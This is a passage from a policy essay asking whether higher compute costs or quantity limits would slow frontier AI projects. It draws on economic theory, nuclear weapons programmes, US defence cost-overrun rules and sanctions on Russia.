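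Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically for many combinations of values, which gives less certainty than a mathematical proof. The model's only input is compute, and it keeps the number of developers fixed, so it cannot show what happens when a high price drives some of them out. The summary concludes that changing compute prices alone does not look especially promising. It suggests that discounts or taxes tied to behaviour, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work better.

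### Taxes or limits?

Governments could also restrict the amount of compute directly. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when a regulator should prefer a limit on quantity to a price. The choice matters because regulators have to guess everyone's costs. If they knew those costs, then for any limit they could set a tax that led to the same result.

Suppose a government wants developers to give up 100 million chip-hours of training. It sets a tax that it expects to achieve this, but it underestimates the value of compute to developers by 50 cents per chip-hour. If each additional million chip-hours they give up is worth one cent more per chip-hour to them than the last, they will give up only 50 million. A limit would have achieved the full reduction, but at a higher cost to developers than the government expected.

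Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly harm and cost change. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over quantities is:

Δ ≈ σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

σ² measures the government's uncertainty about developers' costs. C″ measures how quickly the cost of giving up each further chip-hour rises. B″ measures how the benefit of giving up each further chip-hour changes, and it is negative because the first reductions do the most good. A price works better than a limit when Δ is positive and worse when Δ is negative.

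For example, if σ² is 2 and C″ is 1, then Δ = 1 + B″. A price is then better by 0.8 if harm changes gradually and B″ is −0.2, but a limit is better by 4 if harm rises steeply near some level and B″ is −5. In Weitzman's example, a rescue operation needs a certain number of planes. It is better to order that number than to offer a price for flights, which would be efficient but might bring too few planes.

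Harm from AI could be steep in this way if models become extremely dangerous beyond some level of training. Slightly too much training could then be far worse than slightly too little. Barnett argues that governments need to prevent the training of models past that level, since they could not verify afterwards that every copy was gone. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can also run on just a few.

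But nobody knows where that level is. If it could be anywhere in a wide range, each extra chip-hour adds a little risk, so expected harm rises more gradually. That weakens the case for a limit, although a cautious government could still set one near the bottom of the range.

The formula also fits a cost-insensitive state project poorly. Such a project loses a great deal by giving up compute, so C″ is large and Δ is close to zero, which suggests that the choice between a price and a limit hardly matters. But that result depends on counting the project's losses as losses to society, and a government trying to restrain a foreign rival probably does not care about those losses. If the government mainly wants to keep the rival's compute below some level, a limit is more attractive, because setting a price would require guessing how much the rival is willing to pay.

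Prices do better relative to quantity limits when there are many independent producers, because those who can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. That advantage is smaller for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the theory to places that pollute one another. It concludes that even when governments compete, each should still choose between prices and quantities by comparing the slopes of its own costs and benefits, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

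Algorithmic progress erodes a limit on compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes ten times the permitted compute today will fit under the limit in about two years. If they improve tenfold a year, it will fit in one. Limits therefore also mainly delay projects, unless governments keep lowering them or restrict research.

### The case for raising costs anyway

Raising costs could still be worthwhile even if there is a determined state project, because it can keep some developers out entirely. The smaller country with $12 billion a year, for instance, might give up on reaching the frontier if its money bought half as much.

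Having fewer developers reduces the chances of an accident. If five developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all of them do is 77 percent. With three developers it is 86 percent. Three would also find it easier to negotiate an agreement. However, the safety benefit disappears if the careful developers leave first. If the remaining three each have only a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, their combined chance is 73 percent, lower than that of the original five.

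The projects that remain may also be smaller, at least until the next budget round, and smaller projects can run fewer experiments.

Higher costs also give people more time. Six months could be enough to finish safety tests on a new model or conclude an agreement that is already close, though it is short compared with the two years it takes to build a large data centre. A delay is worth much less if nobody has a plan for using the time, and it can be harmful if it falls only on the developers who would have used the time well.

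A one-time price rise delays a project only once, so holding the project in place would require the price to keep rising. Chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so the price would have to rise about 4.5-fold every year to keep a fixed budget from buying more effective compute. After three years it would be almost 90 times higher. If governments also managed to stop algorithmic progress, the price would need to rise only 49 percent a year, making it 3.3 times higher after three years.

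## Did higher costs stop nuclear weapons programmes?

For eighty years, governments have tried to make nuclear weapons expensive and difficult to build by buying up uranium, blocking exports of equipment and cutting off aid. Nine states have them anyway, and some of those built them while poor and isolated, but many other states that could have built them did not.

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion, so an enrichment plant has to concentrate that isotope. Plutonium forms inside reactors that run on uranium. Both routes therefore start with uranium ore, which only a few countries mined during the Second World War.

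### The attempt to corner uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy up rights to the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the ore for his own programme and wanted to keep it from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. The project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1945 the Trust secured exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo.

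In a December 1945 letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, Groves reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output. He wrote that Soviet ores were so poor that Moscow could probably not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The monopoly therefore depended heavily on cost. If cost did not matter, Groves wrote, the Trust would control only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that countries might develop over the next ten years or more.

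Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, needed 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a larger one to make plutonium. Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that Kurchatov began with 700 grams of powder. In 1943 the Soviet Union tried to buy uranium from the United States, but received only 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds. By May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory still had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide.

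The first large supply of uranium came from defeated Germany. Two Soviet physicists learned that a company had stored uranium in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, and the physicists found more than 100 tonnes in the tenth they visited. Soviet teams took about 300 tonnes of uranium compounds from Germany, enough for the first loads of both reactors. According to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), Kurchatov believed this saved a year.

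Meanwhile, the Soviet Union opened mines in Central Asia and took over others in Eastern Europe. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, gives their output:

| Year | Ore processed in Central Asia (tonnes) | Uranium from that ore (tonnes) | Uranium from Eastern Europe (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 176,600 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 251,400 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 407,500 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 588,400 | 258 | 1,623 |

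In 1949 the Central Asian plants processed about 2,000 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium. The high-grade ore that the West controlled was at least half uranium, so at most two tonnes of it contained the same amount. The Central Asian plants may have needed even more ore per tonne of uranium in the early years, because Medvedev treats the 1947 figure of 66 tonnes as concentrate, which would contain only about 25 tonnes of metal.

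Stalin met much of this cost with forced labour. Volunteers would not go to the Central Asian mines, and at the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry employed only 500 people. Stalin then handed the mines to the secret police, who ran the labour camps. By 1950 the Central Asian operation had 18,000 workers, including 7,210 prisoners and several thousand deportees.

The East German mines were far larger, and Wismut, the Soviet-owned company that ran them, had around 200,000 employees in 1950 and 1951. They included prisoners and conscripts, and the mines had no artificial ventilation to clear radioactive radon gas, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Historical Development*. Accidents and illness were extremely common. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, notes that haste also harmed workers and the environment elsewhere in the programme. A state that can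 make miners bear such harm is less sensitive to price than its official budget suggests.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its forecast that the most probable date was mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces much of this error to analysts' belief that the Soviets were short of uranium. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had reported that 30 tonnes a month of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, were being shipped to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tonnes of such calcium a year. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month, but analysts trusted prewar geological surveys instead and concluded that the Soviets could not have enough ore.

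The monopoly probably did cause some delay. In early 1945 Kurchatov could not have bought 200 tonnes of uranium at any price. The Soviet Union overcame the shortage quickly only because its army occupied part of Germany, and ending it permanently took years of mining. But if Kurchatov was right that the German uranium saved a year, the Soviet bomb would have been delayed only until about 1950 without it. Stalin thought the Americans expected their monopoly to last 10 to 15 years.

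### China without Soviet help

China began its programme in 1955 and depended heavily on the Soviet Union, which promised in 1957 to provide a prototype bomb. Moscow withdrew that promise in June 1959. In the summer of 1960 it recalled about 1,400 experts from Chinese projects, including the nuclear programme.

This happened during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrialisation. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. Food ran short at the nuclear sites too, and Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of weapons research, had to ask military commanders for supplies.

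In the summer of 1961 China's leaders debated whether to suspend their nuclear weapons programme to save money. Foreign minister Chen Yi said China should build the bomb even if its people had to pawn their trousers. Mao decided to continue, and in late 1962 a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai took charge, with authority to obtain what the programme needed from other ministries.

China still had to economise. It concentrated on a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, for which the Soviets had already delivered much of the equipment, and postponed its plutonium production reactor. The Lanzhou plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) recounts that in December 1959 a US Atomic Energy Commission official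 predicted this technology would be unavailable to China for many years. Lanzhou produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested a bomb that October.

John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) that China's nuclear weapons programme cost 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, or about $4.1 billion at the time, up to its first test. That was roughly what China spent on its entire armed forces in 1957 and 1958 combined. Spread over ten years, the cost was about 1 percent of China's 1957 GDP a year, more than twice the share of American GDP that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. China was much poorer than the United States, and it continued the programme through a famine.

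The Soviet withdrawal must have delayed China's programme, but nobody knows by how much. China had already received several years of training, designs and equipment before 1960. Its success is therefore strong evidence that the leadership would accept very high costs, but weaker evidence that a state can build nuclear weapons without foreign help from the start.

### Pakistan under sanctions

Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and sped it up when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In the mid-1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Pakistan then bought parts, most of which also had civilian uses, from suppliers in several countries and built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta within a few years.

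The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment work. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington wanted Pakistan's help against it. In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions and the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion in aid over six years. The National Security Archive describes the American effort to stop the nuclear programme as half-hearted, because Washington gave the Cold War higher priority.

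The United States reimposed sanctions on Pakistan in October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb. It also withheld 28 F-16 fighter aircraft, for which Pakistan had paid about $658 million. Pakistan kept its programme and tested several bombs in May 1998, two weeks after new Indian tests. The United States imposed further sanctions, eased some within months and lifted most of them in 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

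The sanctions hurt Pakistan, but they came too late to affect its decision to start its weapons programme, and Washington dropped them whenever it needed Pakistan for something more urgent. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether reliable sanctions would have worked. Pakistan's leaders also believed they needed the bomb to survive a war with a much larger neighbour, so it is hard to say what penalty would have been high enough.

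Pakistan's success also made the next programmes cheaper. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and kept its programme secret until 2002. Braun and Chyba argue that this trade among developing countries threatens supply-side controls on materials and equipment. These controls depend on sellers agreeing to restrict exports, and the new sellers were not part of the agreement.

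### How cheap did enrichment become?

The gas centrifuge explains much of this spread. It spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier atoms move towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the centre. One machine separates very little, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down. After the war, German and Austrian prisoners helped the Soviet Union develop a simpler, more reliable design.

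One of them, Gernot Zippe, reproduced the design at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The US government then asked Union Carbide to find out how easily other countries could copy it. A team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and ran a working cascade within 15 months. Union Carbide had already estimated in 1960 that an industrial country such as Sweden could be producing weapons-grade uranium in about five years, a less industrial one such as Brazil in six and a half, and a country such as Egypt in about eight with foreign help. In 1964 it raised the estimates for countries like Sweden and Brazil to eight and nine years if they knew nothing of the American work.

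Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now build centrifuges without foreign help, based on the history of their development in twenty countries. The study covered 21 programmes and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Technology was a barrier at first, but that barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

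A small uranium enrichment plant now needs only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. Citing Kemp, Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* puts the price of a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year at perhaps $20 million in 2014. Even if export controls raised that price tenfold, most governments could afford the $200 million, which is less than a third of what Pakistan spent on aircraft it did not receive.

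Kemp's explanation is that the technology for making a bomb has barely changed, while ordinary engineering has kept improving. A machine that needed the best workshops of the 1950s is fairly easy to make today. Kemp concludes that supply controls cannot work forever and that governments should concentrate on why states want the bomb.

But a country that can build centrifuges may still be far from a weapon. The $20 million covers only the plant and leaves out earlier failed attempts and the design of the bomb. Most of the countries with centrifuges never built weapons, so Kemp's cases are better evidence of ability than of how states respond to cost. Kemp also found one or two countries, Libya and possibly Iraq, whose own institutions seem to have held them back. Export controls can make such weaknesses worse, so the controls may still matter for badly run programmes.

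### The states that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look weak because their successes are hard to see. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, governments that depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection have mostly decided not to start nuclear weapons programmes. Those that did were isolated and had less to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

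This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases people can observe are not typical. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 15. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will see a success rate of one in five, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

It is hard to know how many of the 15 would have started a programme without the threat. If none would have, the policy stopped only one government. Miller tested the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The results support it, but the effect of deterrence is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the period, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

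South Korea and Taiwan both started programmes before the new laws and relied on the United States for their defence. South Korea agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, then cancelled the deal in early 1976 after Washington threatened the alliance and the financing for a nuclear power reactor. Taiwan stopped work on plutonium extraction under American pressure in the late 1970s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected to the United States, Washington made Taiwan close a research reactor.

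Miller and Kemp disagree less than their titles suggest, because they examine different costs. Kemp's evidence is about the cost of making centrifuges, which export controls raise. The sanctions Miller studied threaten a country's whole economy and its alliances, and the losses can be thousands of times the cost of a small centrifuge plant. A government might ignore the higher cost of centrifuges and still respond to the threat of sanctions.

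Threats can also backfire. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compared policies against the spread of nuclear weapons and found that some of the most prominent coercive ones carried the greatest risk of making things worse. Offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects, though not in every case.

### What did delay achieve?

Supply controls can be useful even if they only slow a programme down, as the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), a study of their secondary effects. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, similarly concluded that export controls cannot completely block a programme but can give other policies time to work by raising its cost and difficulty. The delay depends on the target country's abilities, the quality of enforcement and above all cooperation among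 suppliers, because nearly all the relevant technologies have suppliers outside the United States.

In the nuclear cases, delay sometimes changed the outcome. A government can fall or make peace with its enemy before its engineers finish, and inspectors or spies have longer to find the project. But China's leaders stayed in power and still wanted the bomb in 1964, so any delay caused by the Soviet withdrawal did not prevent that year's test. Delay is more useful against a programme whose political support is already weak.

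### Why did some states give up?

Volpe (2015) notes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that few countries have acquired the technology to make nuclear material for weapons, and that most of these have delayed building a bomb or decided against it. Their reasons varied, and the price of uranium or equipment was rarely the main one.

Sweden began researching nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the late 1950s its military leaders wanted tactical ones. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so the government postponed the decision while research continued. During the 1960s, officers increasingly worried that nuclear weapons would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Although officially neutral, Sweden could also expect some Western help in a war with the Soviet Union. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

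Cost mattered in Sweden because the armed forces had a limited budget and would have had to give up other weapons to pay for the bomb. The country was rich enough to pay for both, but its politicians did not want the bomb enough to raise the budget. China's leaders chose to pay for the bomb even though they had far less money.

South Africa had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s, despite a United Nations arms embargo. President F. W. de Klerk then had them dismantled as Cuban troops left Angola and white minority rule neared its end. Cost can hardly have been decisive, since the country had already paid for the bombs. These changes in security and domestic politics explain the decision better.

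Libya had oil money and bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network, but never got an enrichment plant working. After years under sanctions, it negotiated with Britain and the United States and gave up the programme in December 2003. Kemp argues in MIT News that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions hindered this. A bigger budget would probably not have fixed those institutions quickly, so they were close to a binding limit on the programme.

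### What carries over to AI?

The Soviet and Chinese programmes strongly support one premise of the argument about AI, that a government which fears a rival may accept almost any cost it can bear. They also show that such governments are uncommon. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, higher costs could keep most states out of the race and leave only the few that care most. Threats of sanctions would work best on countries that depend on the country making them, so an American threat might deter a middle-sized ally but would do much less to deter China.

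However, sanctions against nuclear programmes had a fairly clear target. Most countries have promised by treaty not to build the bomb, and inspectors look for signs that they are trying. No similar agreement forbids a country to train a frontier model. A government would also find it harder to give up AI, because the same systems have many civilian uses.

Weapons-grade uranium and AI chips also differ in commercial demand. Few private companies need weapons-grade uranium, so banning its sale costs industry little. The AI chip market is one of the world's largest, so controls cost sellers a lot of revenue. Sales also fund better chips and algorithms, which later make a state project cheaper. The closest nuclear parallel is the centrifuge, which West German and Dutch researchers developed openly to make fuel for power reactors. Khan stole his blueprints from a commercial plant.

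Kemp's argument about falling costs applies to some AI goals but not others. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after a developer demonstrates a dangerous capability. The cost of reproducing it falls as chips and algorithms improve, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring even if the controls stay the same. Export controls then only delay its spread, and Sytsma suggests using that time to build defences and control the other inputs an attacker would need.

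The target keeps moving for a state that wants to keep up with the AI frontier. A first atomic bomb was valuable even though the United States already had hundreds, but a model that matches the frontier of two years ago may be worth much less in a race, even if it is still dangerous. A delay that hardly mattered to China's leaders in 1964 could therefore matter more to a government trying to lead in AI.

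AI models are also far easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Khan's stolen blueprints saved Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to build the plant at Kahuta and enrich the uranium. A government that steals a trained model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) has the finished product and can run it on far fewer chips than training required. Higher training costs don't prevent such theft and may make it more attractive.

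## What happens when a priority weapons programme suddenly costs more?

Secrecy makes it hard to see how nuclear programmes responded to rising costs. Ordinary weapons programmes are better documented, especially in the United States, where the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when a major programme's costs grow too much. Since 2009 the department has had to end the programmes with the largest overruns unless it certifies that they should continue.

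### How the Nunn-McCurdy Act works

The act applies to the cost of each unit, such as a missile or an aircraft. The main measure divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units. The second measure counts only procurement. The department compares both with the programme's original cost estimate and its latest approved one. If either measure rises too far above either estimate, the programme has a "breach".

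| Type of breach | Growth over current estimate | Growth over original estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more | Report to Congress |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more | Report to Congress, then termination unless the department certifies the programme |

In its defence bill for fiscal year 2006, Congress required cost growth to be measured against a programme's original estimate as well as its current one, because the Department of Defense had been able to avoid breaches by revising the current estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, 11 more programmes had a significant breach as a result.

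A programme manager reports unit costs every quarter, and immediately if there is reason to suspect a breach. If the service's head of acquisition agrees, the department has 45 days to notify Congress. After a critical breach, the department must also work out why costs grew and estimate the cost of continuing, changing the requirements or switching to an alternative. The process can take more than eight months from the first suspicion to the final decision.

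The programme then ends unless the Secretary of Defense, or in practice an under secretary, certifies five things. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists them:

- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
- The new cost estimates are reasonable.
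- The programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management can control further cost growth.

A certified programme has to restructure, and it loses its latest official approval until it gets a new one. But the presumption of termination is weaker than it sounds, because the department that wants the weapon decides whether to end the programme.

A moderate measure that raised chip prices by 25 percent would raise the cost of developing a model by no more than about 17 percent. Under these rules, a Pentagon AI programme would then at most have to send Congress a report. A secret enough programme might not even have to do that, because the act covers only major programmes, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) notes that the legal definition excludes highly sensitive classified ones. Congress has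 set similar rules for major intelligence programmes since 2010.

### How often does a breach end a programme?

Three official counts cover different but overlapping periods, so their totals can't be added together.

| Period | Breaches | Of which critical | Breaches per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 74, in 47 programmes | 39 | 5.7 | GAO |
| 2007–2015 | 37 | 24 | 4.1 | Congressional Research Service, 2016 |
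| Ten years from 2012 | 24 | 12 | 2.4 | Congressional Research Service, 2025 |

Most programmes survived their breaches. In the earliest period, 18 of the 47 programmes breached more than once, and one satellite system did so four times. GAO identified two programmes that the department did not certify, a Navy missile defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. GAO named five others that ended, but could not tell whether the breach was the reason. Even if cost ended all seven, they would be 15 percent of the programmes with breaches.

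The Congressional Research Service names four programmes that ended after a critical breach. Three of them, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, a presidential helicopter and an Army radio, are in its count of 37 breaches since 2007. The fourth, the Navy missile defence system, ended in 2001. Since 2007, there has been about one termination for every eight critical breaches.

These counts probably understate the effect of cost, because they leave out programmes that were certified but later lost their funding. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious troop carrier for the Marines, had breached cost-growth limits twice by 2009. Defence Secretary Robert Gates cancelled it in January 2011 because it was too expensive.

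Surviving programmes often shrink as well, so looking only at survival understates the effect of higher costs. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), programmes with growing costs generally buy fewer units, drop promised capabilities and accept flawed systems years late. The Marines reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters by 45 percent, from 105 to 58, to avoid a critical breach.

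A breach does not always mean that prices went up, because buying fewer units can also cause one. The Air Force planned to buy 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs, then decided it needed only 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose 17 percent.

Overruns also differ from taxes in their causes, which GAO found were mainly engineering and design problems, delays and changes in quantity. Unlike a tax, an engineering problem gives officials reason to doubt that the weapon will ever work, so an overrun might be more likely to end a programme than a tax of the same size. But a tax can apply before a project starts, when it is easy to cancel. Nearly 40 percent of the breaches GAO studied came after the decision to start production, when the department had already spent a lot of money.

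Recent cancellations suggest that lateness can matter more than cost. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes three programmes that ended or faced termination: an armoured vehicle, a frigate and the ground control system for GPS satellites. It attributes all three cases to long delays caused by development problems. The Space Force gave up on the GPS system in April 2026, after 13 years and more than $7 billion, because it doubted the system would be ready in time.

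### The Sentinel missile

The LGM-35A Sentinel is a US nuclear missile that will replace the silo-based Minuteman III. Development started in September 2020. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress that the programme's cost had grown enough to be a critical breach under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, according to *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*.

The review that followed put the cost of a modified programme at $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the estimate from September 2020. Washington Examiner's *DOD restructures Sentinel program after higher-than-expected spending* reports that most of the excess came from the launch facilities and command centres rather than the missile itself. The Minuteman system has more than 600 facilities in five states, and GAO says the Air Force has to replace them all.

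In July 2024 William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, certified the Sentinel programme. He said a "reasonably modified" Sentinel remained essential to national security and was the best option for the military, according to MilitarySpot's *Sentinel Land Based Nuclear Modernization Program to Continue*. He also certified that there was no alternative.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, Congressman John Garamendi, a critic of the programme, objected that the review had not considered whether the country needs so many land-based missiles. His objection helps explain why the cost made so little difference. If officials treat the number of missiles as fixed, a higher cost can change how they build the system but not how many missiles they buy.

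Although LaPlante certified Sentinel, he withdrew its approval for full development and ordered a restructuring. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to dig 450 new silos because it expected this to be cheaper than repairing the old ones. It may now have to buy land for up to 120 of the new silos (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

Sentinel's final cost is still unknown. In July 2026, GAO found that only four of the programme's 15 critical technologies were mature and that it was unclear whether the review's estimates were reliable. General Dale White, who oversees Sentinel, has said that $140.9 billion remains a cap, according to SOFX's *Air Force Sets Early 2030s Target for Sentinel ICBM After Program Restructure*. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that an official said on 5 December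 2026 that new approval for development was near.

The government still plans to replace all 450 silos despite an 81 percent cost increase, but the money did not keep the programme on schedule. The Air Force had expected the first missiles to be ready in 2029 and now aims for the early 2030s. The first launch from a silo will not take place until 2030. The delays may force the Minuteman III to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to a GAO report quoted by Defense One (2026).

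Other programmes may also bear part of the cost. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that Sentinel accounted for more than $36 billion of a $49.3 billion cost increase across 30 major programmes in one year. Unless Congress raises the defence budget to match, the Pentagon has to buy less of something else. A state AI project could be equally insensitive to cost even if the government as a whole is not.

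### Russian weapons under export controls

Sentinel's costs grew mostly because of problems inside the programme. Russia's weapons industry is a better example of costs imposed from outside. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more than 30 governments restricted sales of microchips, machine tools and other military inputs to Russia.

Russia kept buying many of these goods through other countries, at higher prices. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised prices for controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers and 9 percent for buyers elsewhere. Russia's prices therefore rose about 70 percent relative to those other buyers paid.

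Spending on these goods fell less than the governments had hoped. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia's imports of the goods most important on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. That figure is in dollars, so the quantity must have fallen further if prices rose. If prices had risen by 50 percent, for example, Russia would have received 40 percent fewer goods than before the invasion.

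Missile production nevertheless increased. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Russia made 420 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2023, compared with 56 in 2021. Russia publishes no official figures to check these estimates against, but a sevenfold increase is too large to be only a counting error.

One likely reason is that imported parts make up a small share of a missile's cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million, of which $100,000 pays for imported electronics. If the electronics become 87 percent more expensive, the missile costs $1,087,000, or about 9 percent more. A frontier AI project spends a much larger share of its budget on hardware, so the same percentage rise in hardware prices would make it 41 to 58 percent more expensive.

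Russia's demand for missiles was also growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that military spending reached about 7 percent of Russian GDP in 2024, roughly double its share before the invasion. Output rose because the government wanted far more missiles, and it might have risen further without the controls. Higher prices did not prevent a large expansion, but the Russian case can't be used to estimate how sensitive demand was to price.

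Civilian industry fared much worse. Russian car production fell by about two thirds in 2022, and the carmaker AvtoVAZ sold some new Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes because it could not get the parts. Part of the fall was due to foreign carmakers leaving the country, but Russia still found chips for missiles when a carmaker could not get them.

Some inputs were scarce, not just expensive. Machine tools fell in between, since Russia could replace European machines with Chinese ones, although many of these are less precise. The *Financial Times* found that Russia's monthly imports of computer-controlled machine tools from China grew about tenfold between February 2022 and July 2023.

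Gun barrels were harder to obtain. In 2024 the military analyst Pavel Luzin told *The Economist* that only two Russian factories had the Austrian forging machines needed for large barrels, and that each could make about 100 a year. The army needed thousands, and a bigger budget could not quickly provide more forging machines, so Russia took barrels from old Soviet guns in storage. The shortage came close to capping new production, but the stockpile kept it from limiting the war effort.

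### The Superconducting Super Collider

State funding alone does not make a project insensitive to cost. The US government paid for most of the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for an 87-kilometre tunnel in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, partly because the later figure included inflation. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel had been dug.

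Cost was not the only reason. Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, critics accused the managers of waste, and other countries had not contributed as much as the government hoped. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the argument that America had to lead in physics. All of this made the project less valuable to politicians just as it became more expensive.

That June, Space Station Freedom, the predecessor of the International Space Station, survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215. It too was a federal science project with large overruns, but the government had redesigned it to save money. Later that year the government brought in Russia as a partner, which gave the station a purpose in foreign policy. The federal government owned and funded both projects. Their fates differed because politicians wanted the station more, although a single vote could have changed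 the result.

The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter is a better comparison with Sentinel because both were military programmes under the same act. When the helicopter's costs grew, Army Secretary Pete Geren said the Army had a duty to meet the need another way. The Pentagon saw an alternative to the helicopter but none to Sentinel. Priority therefore depends on how much a government wants a capability and whether it can get something similar elsewhere.

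The US government might have an alternative to a state AI project, since it can buy access to models from private companies. If the project became much more expensive, officials could cancel it and still have frontier AI. China's government can't count on access to American models, so it has a stronger reason to pay for domestic ones. It might still back private firms instead of running a state project.

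Calling a project a priority because it survived, and then saying it survived because it was a priority, is circular. To predict what a government will do, analysts need evidence from before the price rises. Speeches are of little use. Analysts learn more from whether the government has already cut other things it values to fund the project, as China did when it kept paying for the bomb during a famine.

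## What have chip export controls done to AI development in China?

American export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of whether outside pressure slows AI development in a country determined to pursue it. Chinese developers now pay more for computing power than American developers and have far less of it, but their best models are less than a year behind.

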